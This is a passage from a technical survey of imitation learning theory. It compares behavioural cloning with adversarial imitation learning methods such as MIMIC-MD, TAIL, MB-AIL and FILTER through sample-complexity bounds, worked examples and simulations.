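The method is more accurate because it only has to match a small part of the expert's behaviour. The expert leaves the covered states in a fraction m of episodes, where m is at most of order |S|H/N. Because the frequencies to be estimated add up to m instead of 1, the estimation error is of order √(|S|m/N) instead of √(|S|/N). Substituting for m gives |S|√H/N per step, or |S|H^(3/2)/N over the episode. With 20 states, 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, these bounds give m = 0.2 and an error per step of 0.02, compared with 0.045 for total-variation AIL. The bound falls as 1/N instead of 1/√N because m also shrinks as N grows.

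For small N, the bound for total-variation AIL also applies to MIMIC-MD and is sometimes lower than MIMIC-MD's own bound. The table gives the worst-case gaps for 20 states and 100 steps, ignoring constants.

| Demonstrations | Cloning | Total-variation AIL | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 (the maximum) | 14 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

The bounds for cloning and total-variation AIL both equal 1 at N = |S|H², which is 200,000 here. With more demonstrations than that, cloning has the smaller bound. Reducing the gap to 0.1 would take 2 million demonstrations with cloning, 20 million with total-variation AIL and 200,000 with MIMIC-MD.

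Each column describes the hardest problem for that method, and the two problems are different, so these figures do not mean that people with fewer than 200,000 demonstrations should prefer AIL. Cloning does worst when mistakes lead to a trap, and total-variation AIL does worst when states do not connect. In the disconnected problem above, cloning was far ahead with only 100 demonstrations. *More Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms with Known and Unknown Transitions* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2021) uses this difference to explain why AIL usually beats cloning in experiments although its worst-case bound is weaker for small gaps, and concludes that comparing the two worst cases directly is not meaningful.

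### Improving the target without giving up the game

Rajaraman and colleagues show in their 2021 paper that MIMIC-MD fits the framework of a game between a reward and a policy, although it looks quite different from one. They start with any estimate of the expert's value that is accurate to within ε for every reward in the class. The reward player then maximises the gap between that estimate and the learner's value, while the policy player minimises it. The resulting policy has an imitation gap of at most 2ε. Total-variation AIL uses the raw shares of demonstrations for the estimate, whereas MIMIC-MD uses the transition probabilities to get a better one. The slow 1/√N rate therefore comes from the estimate rather than the game.

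Xu and colleagues' 2021 paper builds on this with an algorithm called TAIL. For the covered part of the expert's behaviour, TAIL calculates the occupancies exactly from the known actions and transition probabilities. It estimates the rest from the second half of the demonstrations, as MIMIC-MD does. In the one-step example, if the first half includes both states, the targets become the true 0.5 and 0.5, and the policy with β = 0.8 no longer ties with the expert's.

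TAIL then solves the game in small gradient steps and does not force the learner to copy the demonstrations. In the worst case, it needs about the same order of demonstrations as MIMIC-MD, but it uses much less memory than the linear program that Rajaraman and colleagues devised for MIMIC-MD. With 20 states, two actions and 100 steps per episode, TAIL stores about 4,000 numbers and the linear program about 16 million, ignoring constants.

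In the 2021 paper, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that with three or more states, every method has a gap of at least order H^(3/2)/N on some problem, even if it knows the transition probabilities. MIMIC-MD's dependence on the horizon is therefore the best possible in general.

The learner can do better if it can rely on the expert being optimal for the true reward. For problems with three states and a reward only at the last step, Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm, MIMIC-MIXTURE, whose gap is of order 1/N whatever the horizon, apart from logarithmic factors. Without the assumption that the expert is optimal, no algorithm can guarantee even a gap of √H/N with high probability. The assumption makes no difference to the worst case if the learner does not know the transition probabilities and learns only from demonstrations.

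### Why a trap helps the adversarial method

The problem that makes cloning look worst is easy for total-variation AIL. If every wrong action leads to a permanent trap, AIL's average gap is at most of order

min{1, √(|S|/N)},

whatever the horizon. With 20 states and 10,000 demonstrations this is about 0.045, compared with 20 for cloning when H is 100.

The toy case, with two demonstrations and no example of Y at step 1, showed how this works. The mismatch at step 1 was the same whatever the learner did in Y. The right action in Y could be inferred only from step 2, because a wrong action at step 1 would have put the learner in the trap. Cloning does not use that information, so its gap was 0.5, compared with 0 for AIL.

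The argument extends to longer tasks if we work backwards from the end. Take a good state at some step before the last, and suppose the learner already acts correctly from the next step up to the second-last. Making the right action more likely has two effects:

- At the current step, the mismatch falls or stays the same, as it did in the one-step example with states 1 and 2.
- At every later step, the mismatch falls, because the learner is less often in a trap that the expert never visits.

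The total is therefore smallest when the learner always takes the right action, even in states that no demonstration visited. In the disconnected problem, the second effect is missing because actions do not influence later states, so some worse policies have the same total as the expert's. The effect is also missing at the last step of a trap problem. The learner may still act wrongly there, but it loses at most 1 unit of reward, so the bound does not grow with the horizon.

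### One demonstration and a thousand steps

A simulation with 19 good states, one trap and two actions illustrates how large the difference can be. With 1,000 steps and a single demonstration, cloning had an average gap of 998.87 and total-variation AIL had a gap of 0.71.

Cloning's result is easy to check by hand. At each step, the demonstration covers one of 19 equally likely good states. The clone acts correctly there and guesses in the other 18, so it avoids the trap with probability 1/19 + 9/19 = 10/19. Its expected reward is 10/19 at the first step, (10/19)² at the second, and so on, which adds up to about 1.1, compared with 1,000 for the expert.

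Doubling the horizon to 2,000 raised cloning's gap to 1,998.88 but left AIL's at 0.71. At a horizon of 1,000, ten demonstrations instead of one reduced the gaps only slightly, to 997.60 for cloning and 0.55 for AIL.

AIL achieved this with a very inaccurate target. At each step, the single demonstration puts all its weight on one state, while the expert is equally likely to be in any of 19. Over 1,000 steps, the absolute differences between the target and the expert's true occupancies add up to about 1,895, close to the maximum of 2,000. The usual argument bounds the gap by this error, so it gives no useful guarantee here. The learner also cannot match the target, but trying to match it still keeps the learner out of the trap.

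In principle, cloning can overtake total-variation AIL even in trap problems, because its bound falls faster as N grows. If we ignore constants, the two bounds meet at N = |S|H⁴. For 20 states and 100 steps, that is 2 billion demonstrations, by which point both bounds are about 0.0001. A small change to the AIL method improves its bound to order |S|/N, so cloning's bound no longer overtakes it.

Xu and colleagues (2026) write that theory and experiments confirm that AIL overcomes cloning's compounding errors, citing a 2026 journal version of the trap analysis among other work. Trap problems support this claim, but it does not cover problems where errors do not compound. When states do not connect, a mistake at one step has no effect on the next, and total-variation AIL can add errors that cloning would not make.

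### What the trap analysis leaves out

The proof assumes that every wrong action in a good state leads out of the good states immediately and permanently, and that the right action has some chance of leading from any good state to any other. It can allow several right actions if the reward depends only on the state. These conditions are unusually strict. A robot that stumbles can often recover, and a wrong turn may lead to a road that the expert also uses. If a wrong action only makes one ordinary state slightly more likely than another, the learner has to detect that difference despite the sampling error in the demonstrations.

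The main result also assumes an exact solution. If the optimiser stops with a total mismatch ε above the minimum, the guarantee gains an extra term proportional to ε/c. Here c is the smallest probability, over all pairs of good states and all later steps, that a learner taking the right action in the first state will be in the second at the later step. A learner that often falls into the trap has a small c, so the guarantee may be useless. In the simulation, which used gradient methods, ε/c was about 0.44 for 1,000 steps, making the extra term about 3.5. The guarantee still holds, but its bound is much larger than the actual gap of 0.71.

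Another strong assumption is that the transition probabilities are known. *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions*, by Xu, Li and colleagues, studies AIL without this assumption.

Treating every state as unrelated to the others puts cloning at a disadvantage, because a neural network can often do better than guessing in an unseen state. The contrast between 998.87 and 0.71 is therefore extreme, although a similar pattern appears with the simulated robot Hopper when demonstrations are few.

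## Theory: demonstrations and environment trials in large, unknown problems

The adversarial methods in the previous section used known transition probabilities to calculate how often a policy visits each state. Without these probabilities, the learner must try actions to see where they lead. A guarantee must then cover both N, the number of demonstrations, and K, the number of episodes the learner runs itself. The bounds below omit constants and logarithmic factors. They use rewards scaled so that an episode's total is at most 1, so a gap of ε = 0.01 is a loss of 1% of the largest possible total.

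### Why an imitator has to explore

Demonstrations also contain some information about transitions, so in principle K could be zero. But they contain little about actions that the expert rarely takes. Xu and colleagues (2021) calculate that if Syed and Schapire's method estimates the transitions from demonstrations alone, it needs on the order of H³|S|³|A|/ε³ demonstrations. For 20 states, two actions, 100 steps and ε = 0.01, that is 16 quadrillion.

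Trials in the environment are easier to collect than demonstrations, but the learner has to decide what to try. In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward is fixed, so a learner can stop visiting regions that have turned out to be poor. In adversarial imitation learning the reward changes, and the next one may make one of those regions valuable. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a tree in which only one leaf at a time carries a reward. Whenever the reward player moves the reward to another leaf, the learner may have to search the whole tree for it.

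*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that standard adversarial methods can need on the order of |A|^H episodes just to get within half of the best possible value. With two actions (|A| = 2) and 100 steps (H = 100), that is about 10³⁰ episodes. The much smaller bounds below are consistent with this result because they assume either few states or some regularity that lets the learner generalise, whereas the tree used in the proof has more than 10³⁰ states and no such regularity.

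Although an imitator aims only to go where the expert goes, it needs to explore when demonstrations are scarce, because it will end up in states that no demonstration covers and must learn which actions lead back. Shani and colleagues say exploration is unnecessary when demonstrations are plentiful. They ran their algorithm on a small finite problem with and without an incentive to explore. The incentive reduced the total reward lost during training for every number of demonstrations they tried, even when the learner started with transition estimates taken from the demonstrations.

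### Optimistic exploration, step by step

The standard incentive is optimism, which means treating an uncertain action as better than the data suggest. In online apprenticeship learning, the method of Shani and colleagues, each round works as follows:

1. Run the current policy for one episode and count how often each action in each state led to each next state.
2. Turn the counts into estimated transition probabilities.
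3. Add a bonus to the current reward of every state-action pair. The bonus is large for pairs with few visits and shrinks as visits accumulate, typically in proportion to 1/√n after n visits.
4. Work backwards from the last step to estimate the total reward, including bonuses, that follows each action.
5. Take one small step with the policy, towards actions with high estimates, and one with the reward, as in the no-regret scheme.

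A learner that follows an optimistic estimate either does well, because the estimate is correct, or collects the data that will correct it, so it does not repeat the same mistake for many episodes. The bonus only has to cover uncertainty about transitions, because the reward player's function gives the current reward of every state-action pair, visited or not. The learner's knowledge of transitions also remains useful when the reward changes.

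After K episodes, the average imitation gap is at most of order

√(H²|S|²|A|/K) + √(H|S||A|/N).

The first term falls at about the same rate as in reinforcement learning with a fixed reward, so the changing reward slows learning surprisingly little. Xu and colleagues' 2021 comparison of methods uses a tighter figure for the demonstrations, N of order |S|/ε². In the problem with 20 states, this comes to 200,000 demonstrations and 80 billion episodes. If the expert is deterministic, cloning also has a bound of 200,000 demonstrations here and needs no episodes.

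### Exploring before the game starts

MB-TAIL, which Xu and colleagues introduced in the same 2021 paper, separates exploration from imitation. It first uses reward-free exploration, which collects enough data to estimate a transition model that accurately predicts the value of every policy under every reward. The reward and policy players then play their game entirely inside this model, so changing the reward requires no new trials.

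MB-TAIL also uses trials to improve its estimate of the expert's occupancies. TAIL, its predecessor for known transitions, calculates these occupancies exactly for episodes that stay within demonstrated states. Because MB-TAIL handles unknown transitions, it instead estimates them by running a cloned policy in the environment and counting its visits in such episodes. This works because a clone and a deterministic expert act identically while an episode stays in demonstrated states. As before, the second half of the demonstrations provides the estimate for the remaining episodes.

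With a deterministic expert, MB-TAIL needs N of order √H|S|/ε demonstrations and K of order H|S|²|A|/ε² episodes. In the same example, that is 20,000 demonstrations, a tenth of the number for online apprenticeship learning, and 800 million episodes, a hundredth of the number. In small simulations with up to 2,000 episodes, MB-TAIL did better than online apprenticeship learning in a trap problem and in one where states do not connect. Cloning could still beat MB-TAIL in the second problem, as expected from the previous section.

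### Many states described by a few features

All these bounds grow with the number of states, so they are useless for camera images or joint angles. *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs without exploration assumptions* (Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher, 2024) instead describes each state-action pair by a list φ(s, a) of d known features. It assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features, so observing one pair gives information about every pair with similar features.

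The learner replaces visit counts with a d-by-d matrix Λ, the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over past pairs. The bonus is a chosen scale times √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). Suppose there are two features and the learner has seen 99 pairs with φ = (1, 0). Then Λ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. Another pair with φ = (1, 0) gets a bonus of 0.1 times the scale, while a pair with φ = (0, 1) gets a bonus equal to the scale, even if the learner has visited neither pair.

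For finite-horizon problems, Viano and colleagues give two algorithms that differ in the order of moves. The first, ILARL, updates the policy cautiously because the next reward could be anything. In the second, BRIG, the reward player moves first, so the policy player can choose its best response to the reward for the coming episode, using optimistic estimates. This reduces K from order H²d³ log|A|/ε⁴ to order H²d³/ε², a factor of at least several thousand at ε = 0.01. N is of order d/ε² for both.

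The trick does not work for tasks that never end. In those tasks, each round's value estimates build on the previous round's, and a policy that jumps to its best reply can change too much between rounds. ILARL still improves on earlier work that had to assume, for such tasks, that every policy tried during training would vary all the features enough to learn about them. A deterministic policy can easily violate that assumption.

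Viano and colleagues also ran a small navigation test in which the expert took a random action half the time. All six interactive methods they tried beat behavioural cloning with one demonstration, but only ILARL and one other did with two.

### OPT-AIL: general function classes

Neural networks are not linear in known features, and nobody can keep visit counts for them. In *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose OPT-AIL, which replaces the bonuses with a single extra term in a training objective.

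Like the no-regret scheme, OPT-AIL updates the reward and the policy separately. In each round, it runs the current policy for one episode, updates the reward, and then updates the policy.

A no-regret algorithm chooses each new reward function using a loss from every past round. Each loss is the difference between the learner's and the expert's total reward in that round, as a function of the reward. In practice, Xu and colleagues use follow-the-regularised-leader, which picks the reward that best separates the expert from all past policies after subtracting a penalty. This amounts to training the reward on a replay buffer of old episodes, as Discriminator-Actor-Critic does without correcting for their age. Theory therefore supports omitting the correction, at least when the output is a mixture of past policies.

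For the policy update, OPT-AIL fits a function Q_h(s, a) that estimates the total reward from step h onwards. If Q is right, Q_h(s, a) should on average equal the reward r_h(s, a) plus the largest Q_(h+1)(s′, a′) in the next state. The Bellman error measures how badly Q violates this on past data. OPT-AIL minimises

(squared Bellman error on past data) − λ · (largest Q₁ in the first state),

and then takes the action with the highest Q in each state. When two functions fit the data about equally well, the second term selects the one with the higher forecast, so the learner tries out whatever would justify that forecast.

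If the next state is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, even the correct estimate of 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25. OPT-AIL corrects for this by subtracting the smallest squared error that any function in the class could achieve on the same targets.

The guarantee requires N of order log|R|/ε² and K of order H²d_G log(|Q||R|)/ε², where |R| and |Q| are the sizes of the reward class and the class of Q-functions at each step. For an infinite class, the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class replaces its size. The generalised eluder coefficient d_G measures how wrong a Q-function can be about a new policy after fitting the data from the old ones. The class of Q-functions must contain the correct function for every reward in R and be closed under the update used in the Bellman error. The second condition is strong, since enlarging the class can break it.

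Xu and colleagues add that their bound on N is better than cloning's by a factor of H. This holds only if cloning has to learn a separate rule for each step. If it can use one rule for all steps, Foster and colleagues' bound loses the extra factor of H, and the comparison then depends on the sizes of two classes.

### MB-AIL: learning a model of the environment

MB-AIL, the method of Li and colleagues, has the closest match so far between what an algorithm achieves and what is provably necessary. The "MB" stands for model-based, because the learner estimates the transition probabilities themselves and then plans with them. It searches a model class P, a set of candidate descriptions of the environment. Each round has four steps:

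1. Run the current policy for one episode and add it to the learner's data.
2. For every candidate reward, calculate the total reward of that episode minus the average total reward of the N demonstrations. Pass these differences to a no-regret algorithm, which chooses the next reward r_k.
3. Keep every model in P whose log-likelihood on the learner's data is within a margin β of the best model's.
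4. Among all policies and all remaining models, choose the pair that gives the highest value under r_k. Use that policy in the next round.

The final output is a random choice among the K policies.

The third and fourth steps replace the bonuses. Suppose an action has taken the agent through a door in seven of ten attempts. With β = 1, the remaining models give the action a success probability between about 0.48 and 0.87. The planner uses 0.87 if the current reward is high beyond the door, and it can switch to 0.48 without new data if the next reward is high on the near side. After 70 successes in 100 attempts, the range narrows to 0.63 to 0.76.

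Li and colleagues prove that MB-AIL reaches a gap of ε with

N of order σ_E² log|R|/ε² + log|R|/ε,

K of order [σ²(d_E log|P| + log|R|) + 1]/ε² + (d_E log|P| + log|R|)/ε.

Here σ_E² is the variance of the expert's total reward across episodes, under the reward in R that makes it largest, and σ² is the same quantity for the most variable policy the planner could choose. Both are at most 1/4 if total reward lies between 0 and 1. The eluder dimension d_E measures how many state-action pairs in a row can each provide information that the earlier ones did not. The horizon appears only inside logarithms.

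Low variance greatly reduces the number of demonstrations needed in environments with little randomness. With log|R| = 10 and ε = 0.01, a variance of 0.25 gives 26,000 demonstrations, while a variance of 0.01 gives 2,000. If nothing is random, the 1/ε² term in N disappears. It still remains in K, because the no-regret algorithm for the reward has its own error of order 1/√K.

The table compares the leading terms, assuming the total reward is at most 1. If the reward could instead be as high as 1 at each step, each ε would become ε/H.

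| Method | Setting | N | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online apprenticeship learning | Few states | \|S\|/ε² | H²\|S\|²\|A\|/ε² |
| MB-TAIL | Few states, deterministic expert | √H\|S\|/ε | H\|S\|²\|A\|/ε² |
| BRIG | Linear in d features | d/ε² | H²d³/ε² |
| OPT-AIL | General classes | log\|R\|/ε² | H²d_G log(\|Q\|\|R\|)/ε² |
| MB-AIL | General classes | σ_E² log\|R\|/ε² | [σ²(d_E log\|P\| + log\|R\|) + 1]/ε² |
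| Cloning | General classes, deterministic expert | log\|Π\|/ε | 0 |

The methods make different assumptions, so the rows are not a ranking. For example, MB-AIL and the version of cloning in the last row use the same rule at every step, while OPT-AIL allows the rewards and transitions to change from step to step. In the regularised game of Zhou and colleagues, N and K both need only be of order 1/ε.

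### The size of the reward class against the size of the policy class

In the table, the number of demonstrations MB-AIL needs depends on log|R|, while the number cloning needs depends on log|Π|, where Π is the policy class. Li and colleagues explain that cloning has to learn how to behave from the expert, whereas MB-AIL learns only what to aim for from the expert and finds out how to achieve it through its own trials. If there is only one candidate reward, the goal is already known and MB-AIL needs no demonstrations.

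With a stochastic expert, both methods need on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations. Apart from differences in the variances, the method with the smaller class (rewards for adversarial imitation, policies for behavioural cloning) therefore needs fewer. Rewards are often simpler than policies. For example, a reward for reaching a location takes one line to write, while the policy that gets there may have to handle thousands of situations.

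Li and colleagues tested whether rewards are simpler than policies, using a simulated walking robot. Halving the width of MB-AIL's reward network, or removing one of its two layers, reduced the score by less than 2%. Cutting the width of the policy network from 1,024 units to 256 reduced the score from about 4,170 to 705. These results fit the claim, but they are indirect evidence. A small policy network may do badly because it is hard to train, and the experiment did not measure how many demonstrations behavioural cloning would need.

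When the expert is deterministic but the environment is random, cloning needs on the order of log|Π|/ε demonstrations, while MB-AIL still needs on the order of σ_E² log|R|/ε². Cloning only requires observing which actions the expert takes, and the environment's randomness does not obscure them. MB-AIL has to estimate how much reward the expert collects, which varies randomly between episodes even though the expert is deterministic.

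Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rewards and 1,000 candidate policies, the variance is 0.25, and the target is ε = 0.01. Cloning needs about 700 demonstrations and MB-AIL about 18,000. The two methods would need the same number if there were about 10⁷⁸ candidate policies. A policy class can be this large, since a free choice between two actions in each of 260 states already gives that many policies.

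The difference between 1/ε and 1/ε² may come from current algorithms, although Li and colleagues interpret it as a fundamental gap between cloning and AIL. In problems with few states, MB-TAIL, also an adversarial method, needs only on the order of 1/ε demonstrations from a deterministic expert, however random the environment. It copies the expert where the data allow and uses trials to average out the environment's randomness. Nobody has yet extended its estimator to general function classes.

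Cloning can also benefit from a simple reward. If the expert always takes the single best action for its reward, the policy class Π only has to include policies that are best for some reward in R and some model in P, and there are at most |R| × |P| of these. With 1,000 rewards and a million models, log|Π| is at most 20.7, and cloning needs about 2,100 demonstrations at ε = 0.01. The obstacle is computation, because finding these policies means solving a planning problem for each of the billion combinations. MB-AIL's planning step is also difficult, and its practical version approximates it with neural networks.

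### What no method can avoid

Li and colleagues also prove lower bounds for every imitation method, with or without trials. Their hard problem starts in a random state. The first action determines the chance that the agent falls into a failed state, where it stays for the rest of the episode and earns nothing. If it does not fall, it stays in its starting state and collects reward there. One part of the action affects the chance of falling and another part affects the reward, so the learner has to find out about both. For small enough ε, any method that succeeds at least half the time needs

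N of at least order σ²/ε²,

K of at least order σ²(log|P|)² · e^(−N)/ε².

The first bound matches MB-AIL's requirement apart from the factor log|R|. A bound of order 1/ε² for every method can hold only when the expert is stochastic, because cloning needs only order 1/ε demonstrations when the expert is deterministic. The first bound therefore does not settle the dispute about deterministic experts.

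The second bound is close to MB-AIL's K when e^(−N) is not too small, but e^(−N) shrinks very fast as N grows. With σ² = 0.25, log|P| = 20 and ε = 0.005, the bound is 4 million times e^(−N), which is about 27,000 episodes with five demonstrations, 180 with ten, and less than one with sixteen. The factor has to approach zero for large N because cloning can then succeed without any trials.

In this example, the first bound requires on the order of 10,000 demonstrations, and with that many, the second bound imposes no requirement. Ignoring constants, both bounds can matter at once only if σ is not much larger than ε, so that a handful of demonstrations satisfies the first. MB-AIL's use of trials is therefore near-optimal when demonstrations are very scarce. How many trials a learner needs with a few hundred demonstrations is still an open question.

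### Starting from the expert's states

Optimism makes the search for reward systematic, but the learner may still explore states the expert would never visit. The demonstrations show which states a good policy tends to visit, so Swamy and colleagues (2023) reset the learner to states from the demonstrations. This lets it practise the end of a task before it has learned to get there.

The first algorithm works backwards from the last step. It places the learner in states that the expert reached at that step and trains a policy for it. It then moves one step earlier, tries an action there, and follows the policies already trained for the later steps. At each step the learner only has to choose among the available actions, not among all paths through the tree. For an average error of ε per step, each stage takes of order H³|A|²/ε² episodes, multiplied by the logarithm of the class sizes. With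 100 steps, two actions and ε = 0.1, that is 400 million episodes per stage and 40 billion in total without the logarithm, compared with 10³⁰ in the worst case without resets. A second algorithm trains one policy for all steps by resetting to a random point in a random demonstration.

The drawback is that the learner practises only from the expert's states, so an early mistake may take it somewhere it has never practised. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the gap can be as large as order H²ε, as in the classical bound for cloning.

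In milder cases the method still has an advantage over cloning, because it takes the learner's own later mistakes into account. Swamy and colleagues give an example with three rows, in which the expert stays in the middle row and any time in the bottom row is heavily penalised. Suppose the learner's second-step policy sometimes moves down by mistake. A clone goes straight at the first step, as the expert did, so a later slip takes it into the bottom row. A learner that practises complete endings finds that moving up first is safer, because the same slip then takes it only to the middle.

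To limit the damage from early mistakes, Swamy and colleagues' method, FILTER, starts some episodes from expert states and others from the usual beginning. They tested it on mazes and on simulated robots with random disturbances. In four of the five tasks, it found good policies much faster than the same method without resets to expert states. Resetting half the time worked best for walking and running, and resetting every time worked best for mazes, where exploration is harder.

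FILTER needs an environment that can start from any chosen state. Most simulators allow this, and a language model can continue from part of a demonstrated text. A physical robot usually cannot be put back in the middle of a movement, at the same speed and with the same objects in the air.

### Hybrid training: competing with the expert only

Ren and colleagues avoid the need for resets by no longer requiring the policy player to find a best reply to the current reward. Suppose that reward gives 1 for the expert's path through a tree and 2 for a leaf somewhere else. A best reply has to reach the leaf worth 2, which may mean searching the whole tree. But the no-regret argument for AIL only requires the policy player to do as well as the expert on average over the rewards it faces, so earning 1 is enough here. If the policy player meets that requirement, it will also do as well as the expert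 under the true reward.

This lets the learner use reinforcement-learning methods that are guaranteed only to compete with a policy represented in their data. Ren and colleagues' algorithm HyPE uses hybrid training, in which the learner fits its value estimates to a mixture of its own episodes and the expert's. From the first round, the mixture includes examples of a path that earns reward, so the learner does not have to discover one by chance. A second version, HyPER, fits a model of the environment to the same mixture and performs the resets inside the model, where it can start from any state.

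Both guarantees again contain a factor of H², and HyPER's also depends on how accurate its model is. HyPE's guarantee requires conditions on the class of Q-functions similar to those for OPT-AIL. Ren and colleagues leave open how far errors compound when the policy class does not contain the expert's policy.

Their hardest test was a large maze in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk to a goal without any reward signal. The earlier interactive methods, including FILTER, scored zero. Swamy and colleagues had reported good results for FILTER on such mazes, but those runs also used hybrid training. HyPE made some progress but scored lower than cloning until Ren and colleagues added resets in the real simulator. HyPER beat cloning without those resets, and it reached cloning's score with about a tenth of the interaction HyPE needed with resets.

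## Theory: when the adversarial objective and maximum likelihood agree

If the policy player gets an entropy bonus, the objectives of behavioural cloning and AIL are closely related, and in some environments they are the same. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove when they are the same, and also show that the adversarial objective needs fewer demonstrations than earlier bounds implied.

### Two ways to score a reward

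With a bonus of β times the entropy, each reward r has a single best policy, written π_r. As in IQ-Learn, it follows from the best achievable values V_h(s) and Q_h(s, a), which include the bonuses:

π_r(a | s) = exp[(Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s))/β].

The learner therefore only has to choose a reward. Two scores are available, and lower is better for both:

- The min-max loss is V* minus the average total reward of the demonstrations, where V* is the average of V₁ over first states. The reward player in AIL minimises this loss if the policy player always makes its best reply. IQ-Learn minimises a discounted version with an added reward penalty.
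- The negative log-likelihood is the average of −Σ_h log π_r(a_h | s_h) over the demonstrations. This is the loss that cloning minimises, but here the search covers only the policies π_r for rewards in R.

The adversarial objective and maximum likelihood select the same reward, or rewards with the same best policy, when demonstrations are unlimited. They also agree with a finite number of demonstrations if nothing in the environment is random.

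### The return decomposition

The proof compares the two scores on a single trajectory:

1. Taking logarithms in the formula for π_r gives −β log π_r(a_h | s_h) = V_h(s_h) − Q_h(s_h, a_h).
2. Q_h(s_h, a_h) is the reward r_h(s_h, a_h) plus the average of V_(h+1) over the possible next states.
3. Let δ_h be the value of the state that actually came next, V_(h+1)(s_(h+1)), minus that average. It measures how lucky the transition was.
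4. Substituting gives −β log π_r(a_h | s_h) = V_h(s_h) − V_(h+1)(s_(h+1)) − r_h(s_h, a_h) + δ_h.
5. When we add this up over the episode, the values cancel except for V₁(s₁), which equals V* plus the luck δ₀ of the first state.

The result is

−β Σ_h log π_r(a_h | s_h) = V* − Σ_h r_h(s_h, a_h) + (δ₀ + … + δ_(H−1)).

The left side is β times the negative log-likelihood, and the right side is the min-max loss plus the total luck. Luck averages to zero whatever policy the expert follows, so with unlimited data the two scores differ only by the factor β. In a deterministic environment every δ is zero, so this holds for any set of demonstrations.

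The adversarial objective and maximum likelihood also agree when only the first state is random, as long as the min-max problem takes its first states from the demonstrations. Text generation fits this case because only the prompt varies.

### What random transitions change

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a two-step example to show how the scores can disagree. The agent starts in state 1. Action a leads to state 2, and action b leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. At the second step, action a earns w₁ in state 1 and w₂ in state 2. All other rewards are zero. In the only demonstration, the agent takes b, lands in state 2 and then takes a. With β = 1, the scores for four choices of reward are as follows.

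| w₁ and w₂ | Min-max loss | Luck | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of b at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 | 0.28 |
| −1 and 3 | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 | 0.20 |
| −4 and 2 | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 | 0.26 |
| 4 and 2 | 1.401 | −0.946 | 0.455 | 0.72 |

The second reward is halfway between the first and the third, but its negative log-likelihood is higher than either of theirs. A search that improves the likelihood in small steps can therefore get stuck in a local minimum of the negative log-likelihood that is not the global one. The min-max loss avoids this problem because it is convex in the reward. For any fixed policy the loss is linear in the reward, and the maximum of several linear functions is always convex.

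The fourth row shows how the min-max loss goes wrong with so little data. The loss compares total rewards, so it favours rewards that make state 2 attractive. The policy for such a reward mostly takes a, which always leads to state 2, although the demonstrator took b. The likelihood depends on the choice of b itself, so it favours a high reward in state 1, which is the only good reason to take b. With many demonstrations, half of the choices of b would end in state 1, and the two objectives would agree.

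### Why this does not make AIL the same as cloning

The equivalence applies to maximum likelihood over the policies π_r, whereas behavioural cloning can search any policy class. In the one-state example, the expert chooses action 1 with probability 0.7. If every reward in R is the same for both actions, the only available π_r chooses each action half the time, so the adversarial objective and maximum likelihood both select that policy. A cloned policy that can take any probability instead matches the frequency in the demonstrations. Finding π_r also requires planning ahead, which behavioural cloning does not.

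There is also a result in the other direction. For any policy class whose log-probabilities are bounded, we can define a reward class by

r_h(s, a) = β log π_h(a | s).

Minimising the min-max loss over these rewards is the same as behavioural cloning over the policy class, even with finite data and random transitions. Under such a reward, the best achievable value V_h(s) is zero in every state, because the action probabilities add up to 1. There is therefore no need to correct for random transitions and no reason to plan ahead.

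Cloning is therefore a special case of entropy-regularised AIL, but it does not use the environment's dynamics. With these rewards, AIL cannot make the kind of inference that let it find the right action in an unseen state of the trap example.

### A 1/N rate for linear rewards

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour next study rewards of the form r = θ · φ, where φ contains d known features and the weights θ are bounded. Because the min-max loss is curved, their bound on the excess loss shrinks as 1/N, whereas earlier bounds in this setting shrank as 1/√N.

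In the one-state example with β = 1, let action 2 earn nothing and action 1 earn θ. The min-max loss is

log(1 + e^θ) − p̂ · θ,

where p̂ is the share of demonstrations with action 1. The data affect only the linear term, so a sampling error tilts the curve without changing its shape. The lowest point moves roughly in proportion to the tilt, and the loss from choosing the wrong point grows with the square of that movement. If p̂ is 0.6 instead of 0.7, the learner's KL divergence from the expert is 0.022. If p̂ is 0.69, the error is ten times smaller and the divergence is 0.00024, about 90 times smaller. Sampling errors typically shrink as 1/√N, so the divergence shrinks as 1/N.

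For longer tasks, they prove that the curvature cannot change too quickly as θ changes, so the same argument works near the best θ. If the environment is deterministic and the expert follows π_r for some r in the class, the average divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectories is about d/(2N) for large N. With d = 20 features and N = 1,000 demonstrations, that is 0.01. The formula does not include the horizon, and the demonstrations do not have to cover every state. If no reward in the class fits the expert exactly, the bound compares the learner with the best policy that a reward in the class can produce.

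A lower bound shows that no method can improve the rate in this deterministic case. Even if the learner already knows θ to within an arbitrarily small region, for large enough N every method has a squared error of at least cβd/N, with probability at least 1/2, on some expert in that region. This error weights each direction of θ by the curvature of the loss. The proof gives a constant c of only about 0.00014, so the upper and lower bounds depend on d and N in the same way but differ in size.

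Foster and colleagues obtain the same d/N rate for cloning when d features describe the logarithms of the expert's action probabilities. If we ignore the resources needed for planning, the choice of method again depends on whether the expert's reward or its policy has the simpler description.

### The price of convexity

Random transitions can make the min-max loss much less efficient than the likelihood. Suppose action a wins with probability 0.6 and action b with probability 0.4, the reward is θ for a win, and β = 1. The expert has θ = 0, so it chooses each action with equal probability. The likelihood uses the expert's choices, while the min-max loss uses only the number of wins, which depends mostly on chance. The outcome has variance 0.25, of which the choice of action accounts for 0.01. For large N, the min-max loss therefore needs 25 times as many demonstrations to estimate θ with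 the same accuracy.

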